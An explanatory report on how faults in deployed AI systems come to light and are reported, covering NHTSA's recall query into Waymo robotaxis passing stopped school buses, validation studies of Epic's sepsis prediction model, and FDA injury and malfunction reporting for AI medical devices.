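On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall adequately dealt with the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, almost three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency will also investigate what caused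 those later incidents. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean the agency has found that the earlier one failed.

NHTSA's count shows that the violations continued, but not how much the repair helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the autumn of 2026, the period after the repair included roughly nine months of school. More than half of the incidents could then have happened after the repair even if the cars had become only a quarter as likely to pass a bus. The fleet also grew, so the cars probably met more buses.

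A fair test would divide the violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. But Bot Mutiny found that the document that opened the query marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This could be consistent with NHTSA's account if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. A lack of citations is weak evidence in a city without cameras on its school buses, but it would mean more in Austin, because the district had been catching Waymo's cars regularly. A lack of citations there would also suggest that Waymo's changes after January helped more than the update named in the recall. The company has told the public much less about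 those later changes.

### Why the crash-reporting order missed it

NHTSA learned of the fault from the news, although it already had a compulsory reporting system for self-driving cars, the Standing General Order. Cruise filed its incomplete crash reports under this order, which was first issued in 2021. The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include manufacturers, developers and operators. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers both self-driving systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

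NHTSA loosened the order, effective June 2025. It dropped a one-day deadline for some reports and no longer requires reports in months without crashes or most duplicate reports of the same crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current deadlines.

| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
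|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not verified the information. If it later receives important new information, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. The public can download the reports, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies may ask to keep the narrative confidential and do not have to state how far their cars drive. A company may therefore report more crashes simply because it has a larger fleet.

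The order counts an event as a crash only if the car hits someone or something, or its driving contributes to another vehicle doing so. A company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that drives past a school bus's stop arm without causing or contributing to a crash. Waymo found no collisions related to the fault that led to its recall, so it could have complied with the order without telling NHTSA about any of the violations.

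On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened an investigation that month. By contrast, it had opened its investigation of the Atlanta event 25 days afterwards, in response to a video.

In the spring of 2026, NHTSA invited comments on extending the order for three years. Some proposed wider reporting, but in May the agency declined to add near misses, or cases in which the automation prevented a collision, because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It had just narrowed the order to the kinds of crash that had proved most useful in its investigations, and it did not want to reverse that. The agency said it can also use complaints and media reports, and that a separate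 law still requires manufacturers to report safety defects.

NHTSA's concern about volume makes more sense for near misses in general than for school bus violations. Companies would first have to agree on how close a near miss is, and a large fleet might then produce thousands of reports of harmless swerves and hard stops. The law already defines a school bus violation, and Waymo's own monitoring was able to find it. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours to prepare and that the whole order takes companies about 19,200 hours a year. At two hours each, even 300 school bus reports a year would add only about 600 hours. NHTSA could reconsider the issue when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

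### What Waymo does with an incident

The recall report gives a rare outline of how Waymo handles a fault internally. Monitoring flags individual events, and engineers look for patterns in them. A committee then decides whether the repair can wait for the next release. Waymo tests the repair, installs it on the fleet in stages, and has a separate board decide whether to file a recall. In this case, Waymo began installing the repair about six weeks after the first event it later tied to the fault.

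The outline leaves out most of what another developer would want to copy. Waymo wrote that it released the repair after "successful validation", but it did not describe the tests or state what counted as success. It did not mention simulation or retraining in the report. Nor did it specify whether it now checks how every new version handles stopped school buses before release, which would be the obvious regression test after a fault like this.

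In December 2025, Waymo went to Austin to collect data on the district's buses. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had collected the data with the district, covering "various light patterns and conditions", and was reviewing the results. Such recordings would help train a model to recognise a bus's signals and test it afterwards. They would help less with a car that recognised the signals but drove on because its software had determined that it was in the way. Waymo may have found a second problem after the recall, or it may have been being thorough. It has not said publicly whether it retrained any model with the data.

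NHTSA can demand much more information from inside the company. A week before the recall filing, it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covered the causes and contributing factors of each incident and how the company had learned of it. NHTSA also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, any video of the remote workers' involvement, and a rendering of the paths the software had predicted for other road users. The request included drafts of test reports, every relevant design change since March 2020, and changes planned for the next 120 days. A company that fails to answer risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

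These records would show whether Waymo diagnosed the fault correctly, but NHTSA collects them to decide whether the company must do more, and much of them may stay confidential. Koopman expects other developers to learn more from the NTSB, whose recommendations could make public some lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself. He estimates that the NTSB's final report will take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the soonest. Until then, competitors have only a few paragraphs in a recall report to help them judge whether their own cars could make the same mistake.

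### The case for keeping the cars on the road

When Waymo announced the recall, it defended its refusal to pause. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that the company's rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was one-twelfth that of human drivers. Waymo also believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

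If the pedestrian figure is right, the district's demand could have made children less safe. It would have taken the robotaxis off Austin's streets for about eight hours a day, and human drivers would have made many of those trips, including while children were walking to school. Human drivers are also bad at stopping for school buses. On 12 January, four vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car moved.

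But the pedestrian figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and a car that is very good at avoiding pedestrians overall can still handle one situation dangerously. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and Waymo published no figures with its claim to be better than human drivers, so neither settles the matter. Koopman also argues that if the fault was new, Waymo's long safety record could not have predicted it, because the cars had driven most of the miles in that record with older software. A faulty release endangers children on many more routes than one bad driver does, because thousands of cars receive it within weeks.

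A few months later, Waymo responded more cautiously to a different fault. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company temporarily restricted where its robotaxis could drive, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that driving through such a zone at speed raises the risk of a collision.

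A restriction on certain roads costs a robotaxi company much less than taking its cars off the streets for eight hours every school day, which may explain the different decision. Waymo also had cheaper options in Austin. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online software that tracks school buses to keep its cars away from them until the fix was shown to work.

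## The Epic sepsis model and its second version

Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes software for hospital records, supplies a sepsis model that other organisations run on their own patients. Waymo, by contrast, owns its robotaxis and could replace the software in all of them in under two weeks. Researchers published a detailed criticism of Epic's model in 2021, and Epic released a retrained version the following year. Some of the same researchers have since tested that version too.

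Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs also fit many other conditions. Epic's model uses data from the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software can show a warning to a doctor or nurse who opens the patient's chart.

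### How Epic built version 1

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight (a coefficient), adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. All other hospitals received the same coefficients.

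A developer also has to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan, described Epic's choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

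### The test at Michigan

Singh chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning at his hospital, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. With Andrew Wong and other colleagues, he compared the scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with what happened to the patients. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

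The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

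Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value was 12%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

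Even a much better model would produce mostly false alerts, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and 30 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 18 of those 30 and wrongly flags 97 of the other 970, so only 18 of its 115 alerts, or about 16%, are right. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would flag 120 of them and 80 others, and 60% of its alerts would be right.

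### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

That answers part of the complaint about alerts. But the hospital used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases at that threshold, and raising it would have made the model miss more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

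Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so they could have benefited from the alerts. But staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

The company also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that administrators at its customers could see the full formula. So in principle, any of the hundreds of hospitals using the model could have run Michigan's test. The researchers described their test, which came three years after the model's release, as the first independent validation.

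### A failure that left no incident to report

The finding came from a hospital checking its own software, not from an incident report to Epic or to the federal regulator of medical devices. Such failures rarely produce a report. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears, and the doctor who diagnoses sepsis hours later has no reason to look up the old score. When an alert is false, staff learn to click it away as a nuisance. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, doctors tuned the alerts out or hospitals turned them off. Turning them off solves the hospital's problem without telling the developer what was wrong with the model.

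Public databases recorded the case only after the study had made the news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 123* gives the date as 1 August 2021, almost two years after the last hospital stay in the study. The OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021) also relies on the study's results. Neither entry identifies a patient whom the model harmed. The model probably did harm some patients among the 1,709 cases it missed, but clinicians treated many of those patients in time without an alert, and a validation study cannot show which of the others an alert would have saved.

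### From useless to good

Later studies of version 1 reached very different results, partly because researchers counted different scores. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of counting them, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also dropped scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. Earlier scores rest on less data, which may explain some of the drop, but this early period, before treatment starts, is when a warning is most useful.

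The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals that one research team studied. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

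The best evidence in Epic's favour came from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth reported that patients whose clinicians saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Epic (2021) publicised the result three months after the Michigan paper. The two findings are compatible because an alert that ranks patients poorly can still speed up treatment if a department has staff ready to act on it. In Cleveland, the alerts also went to pharmacists.

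Two emergency departments in Houston had much less success with the model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases in the six hours before onset. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. The Houston hospitals had switched on version 1 in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan paper and shortly after Epic had released its replacement.

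### What Epic changed

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110. Training adds many small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn that a fast pulse means something different in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had surgery. A weighted sum cannot do this unless its designers add that combination as an input.

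Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, did this. Epic had developed the model on data from three other health systems and fixed its structure, inputs and training settings. Mass General Brigham's staff matched each input to the corresponding item in its records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

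Epic changed the training target from billing codes to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a standard organ failure score. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics in hospital records. Epic made the model rely less on antibiotic orders as a warning sign, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, but these orders still help determine which patients count as cases. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected still counts as not having it. Singh's objection that clinicians miss sepsis therefore still applies, though less strongly than it did to billing codes.

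### Whether the criticism prompted the changes

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. It described the upgrade as an ordinary software improvement and said customers received it in August 2022, but Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. STAT's *Epic's overhauled sepsis model* (2022) places the overhaul after STAT's own investigations of the model's false alarms, but this does not establish that the investigations caused it.

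If Epic's date is right, the paper did not start the project. It could still have shaped the design, because Epic had more than a year of development left. The changes closely match the published objections: a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, less weight on antibiotic orders, and local training for a model that did not transfer well between hospitals. But a competent team could have found the same weaknesses on its own or heard about them from customers.

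Epic's explanation for the new definition is only partly convincing. A spokesperson said Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model. But experts published that definition in 2016, two years before the release of version 1, so Epic had time to reconsider its target before hospitals started using the model. The public evidence doesn't show how much the criticism contributed to the change, though a dated design document or an engineer's account might.

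### Version 2 in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of the new version. The test covered 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own data. Version 2 produced the live alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. For the alert figures, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

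| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Version 1 had failed this test in the earlier Michigan study.

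The alerts improved less. Their positive predictive value roughly doubled, from a range of 7% to 14% in version 1, but at least 74% of the patients flagged by version 2 did not develop sepsis. In the first hour, the model also gives unreliable scores until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then (last row of the table). At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were presumably ill when they arrived, so staff might not have learned much from a warning.

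Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 saved lives. Their accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. But they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, so this is unlikely to have inflated the figures by much.

### How the result depends on the counting

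Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, a definition based on Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A hospital that buys the model to improve its Medicare results could therefore judge it differently from one that wants to track infections.

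The mix of patients also raises the overall AUC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected. Version 2 seems to give useful warnings before clinicians act, but an AUC of 0.89 overstates how good they are.

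Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, looked at what researchers count as one prediction. They tested the general version of the model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The usual method counts each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But the method ignores, for example, a false alert two days before a patient developed sepsis, even though a nurse still had to deal with it.

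When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often silence further alerts for a patient after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. At Tufts, simulating an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later correct one. Hospitals that silence alerts should check which ones they lose.

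### A different model in every hospital

By August 2025, nearly three years after the release of version 2, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Having to train version 2 locally may be one reason for the delay, since each organisation needs suitable data, people who can match up the inputs, and time to test the result.

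The second version also splits the developer's role between Epic and the hospital. Epic chooses the inputs, target and learning method, while the hospital supplies the final training data and chooses the threshold. A failure at one hospital could therefore come from Epic's choices or the hospital's. Under the thresholds in the four-system study, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Michigan's finding about a particular score would be of little use to Emory, although both had bought the same product.

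Some lessons still apply across hospitals. The missing blood count affects every hospital, and only Epic can redesign the model to work without it. Other faults may be confined to one hospital. If doctors there often overlook sepsis in young adults, they will record those patients as not having it, and training on those records could teach the model to overlook them too. Retraining the model at another hospital would neither reveal nor correct that fault.

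Local training is still a reasonable idea, given how badly version 1 performed at new hospitals. The model's AUC for individual predictions was higher at the hospitals that had trained it locally than at Tufts, which had not. But the studies differed in methods and patients, and none compared the general and local versions side by side. Wong and colleagues could not do so because all four of their health systems had already adjusted the model.

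Hospitals can run the same test even if they don't use the same model. In the four-system study, each site ran the same analysis with the same definition of sepsis, and no patient data left the site. Epic could ask its customers to do this routinely and collect the results, which would help it distinguish a fault in its design from a problem at one hospital. Epic's own figures for version 2 cover three sites, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. These agree fairly well with the independent results, but Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as the source.

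## Injury and malfunction reports on AI medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device companies to report injuries. The core rules date from 1995, when a typical device was a stent or a hip implant, and they now also cover software that reads scans or shows surgeons where their instruments are. A hospital that learns of a serious injury must tell the manufacturer, so in principle the report reaches a company that can retrain the model.

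### How a report travels

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists separate duties for manufacturers, importers and places that treat patients, such as hospitals and nursing homes.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
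| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. This covers some near misses, but hospitals don't have to report malfunctions at all. If a program fails to detect bleeding on a brain scan and a radiologist spots it in time, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The manufacturer would probably have to report the failure, but only if it heard about it.

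FDA regulations require manufacturers to treat any written, electronic or spoken allegation about a device's safety, reliability or performance as a complaint, and to evaluate whether it is reportable. Manufacturers must also investigate each event they report and evaluate its cause. The company that knows the model best therefore does the investigation, but it also has to write an account that an injured patient's lawyer may read.

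FDA publishes the reports in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. MAUDE holds the last ten years of reports, and FDA says in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that it updates the database monthly. In March 2026 FDA launched a platform for reports on all the products it regulates, which it expected to replace MAUDE by the end of May. MAUDE was still in use over the summer, since The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) in August. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new platform may let people search device reports back to 1986 and chart them, but companies' reporting duties stay the same. Details left out of a report will still be missing on the new platform.

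### What 943 reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports. bioMérieux's laboratory system for identifying microbes in patient samples had 319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes. Another 275 involved DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app.

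Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product type doesn't support the 98% figure, because the four most-reported types account for only 776 reports, or 82%, and four individual devices cannot account for more than that. Either way, the database contains almost no information about most AI devices on the market.

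The number of reports on a device is not a reliable measure of its safety. A device may have many reports because its manufacturer is unusually careful about reporting or because many more people use it, and a device with few reports may still be unsafe. The database has only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, and in both the system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

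Companies coded 91% of the 943 reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on devices without AI. Another 84 reports described injuries and two described deaths. Many reports lacked basic facts.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
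| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Locations are missing throughout the database, not only from AI reports. Some of the other gaps may come from the glucose monitor, whose users report problems from home and are not usually health professionals. DarioHealth wrote in one report that a user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that nobody had answered its repeated messages. In such cases, the manufacturer knows little more about the problem than the public does.

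Other researchers have counted quite different numbers of reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports on 36 of the 691 AI devices it examined. Reuters found at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The studies cover different years and devices, and each team had to match the reports to FDA's list of AI devices, which the agency says is incomplete.

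Many manufacturers can also combine malfunctions into a quarterly summary. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classed 552 of 903 AI devices as eligible. Summaries save work when a company receives the same minor complaint repeatedly, but they can omit details an investigator needs. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of summary reports on all kinds of devices, which companies filed under exemptions that FDA had not made public. In 38% of these reports, the company entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. In another 11%, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

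### Whether the algorithm was at fault

Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' sample involved users of the Dario glucose monitor. In November 2018, a woman called the company to report her husband's death, which later proved unrelated to the device. In February 2019, another caller reported the death of a spouse who had many health problems, and there was no sign that the monitor had contributed. FDA reserves the "death" category for cases in which the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused the death. A count of AI device deaths based on that category would therefore include these two, despite no evidence that the monitor contributed to either.

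An injury report from January 2019 concerns HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A patient got a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and had another scan. Doctors found that the first result had been a false negative and urgently sent the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

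Babic and colleagues call the "injury" label inaccurate because the device itself did not cause the harm. That seems too strict, since under FDA's rules user error is one of the ways a device can contribute to an injury, and HeartFlow may have been right to file the report as an injury. But the label doesn't show whether the algorithm failed, a person made a mistake, or the software's output misled the person. The only public evidence of which happened is HeartFlow's own finding, and nobody independent checks such findings before companies file them.

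The same difficulty arises with Medtronic's AI-assisted implantable heart monitors. At least 16 reports alleged that the devices had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed. If Medtronic is right, retraining the model would have done little for most of these cases, and a clearer display might have done more. But Medtronic declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders can't check its findings.

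### Faults that no single patient shows

Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program has not necessarily malfunctioned, because it also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong. But someone has to look at all 100 cases to see this, and FDA's form is for reporting one event at a time.

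Babic and colleagues describe several faults that the form does not capture for this reason. In concept drift, the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answer changes. For example, a tool for deciding which patients to admit may be trained on general hospital patients and then used to help manage an intensive care queue, where the same blood pressure implies a different risk. In covariate shift, that relationship stays the same but the patients change, as when a model trained on obese younger men is used on slimmer older men. A model can get steadily worse without any single event that a nurse would recognise as a malfunction.

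A fault that affects one subgroup of patients is just as hard to see. If a program misses 5% of fractures in most patients but 20% in patients over 80, a doctor who sees one missed fracture in an 85-year-old cannot tell whether it belongs to the expected 5% or to the excess. Even if the doctor files a report, the form has no field for an error rate. Michigan's researchers needed data from tens of thousands of hospital stays to show how badly Epic's sepsis model performed.

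The codes for device problems also fit software poorly. In FDA's counts for all devices from April to August 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times, and the code for cases where no suitable term exists appears 15,295 times.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report to FDA every three months if they have significantly changed a model's training data or if the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also compare results among similar patients and across demographic groups. This would reveal drift much better than individual reports do, but it depends on manufacturers knowing which patients their devices are used on. A manufacturer that sells software to a hospital may not learn that the hospital has started using it in intensive care.

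### Which devices companies recalled

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because it means a company has decided its device needs correcting. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers combined the MAUDE reports with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and sorted the problems into 27 categories.

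Usage problems, where people did not use the software as the manufacturer expected, were the most common type among the 43 recalled devices. They applied to 12 devices, while software problems applied to 11 and faulty output to 10, so a single extra recall could change the order. The researchers write in their summary that usage problems "most often triggered recalls". Their data can't show this, because they recorded only whether someone had reported a problem with the device by August 2024. The company may have recalled the device for another reason, and the report may have come after the recall.

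Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, and 31 of the 872 without one. After allowing for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems multiplied the rate of recall by 3.3. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.97 and 10.7 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes no difference. The model included more than 30 characteristics, but there were only 43 recalls, and many of the characteristics appeared in only a few devices.

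The uncertainty grows when the model predicts outcomes for a particular type of device. For example, the model's estimated chance of recall within a year is 49% for a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware, has no clinical performance study, and has a usage problem in a European safety notice. The interval runs from 10% to 98%, which is too wide for a hospital to base a purchase on.

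Recalls are much more clearly linked to hardware. Companies recalled 12% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2% of those that were software alone. Lin and colleagues examined 113 recalls of 40 AI devices and attributed 75% of the recalls to software. But the examples include flipped images, slow start-up and scans sent to the wrong patient's file, any of which could come from ordinary code. Companies also recalled two scanners because lubricating grease could leave marks on images of the head. Only a few examples, such as a program whose low sensitivity delayed diagnoses, sound like problems a developer would fix by retraining. The number of AI device recalls is therefore a poor measure of how often the AI went wrong.

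### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. They work close to the brain, eyes and major arteries, often without a direct view of the instrument's tip. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system now used machine learning. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared injury and malfunction reports sent to the FDA before and after the change.

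There were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the system's first three years or so on the market, when it had no AI. After AI was added, FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened because the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged.

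Both stroke patients are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that the surgeon, who was also a paid consultant to Acclarent, warned the company about unresolved problems before the release. It also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential.

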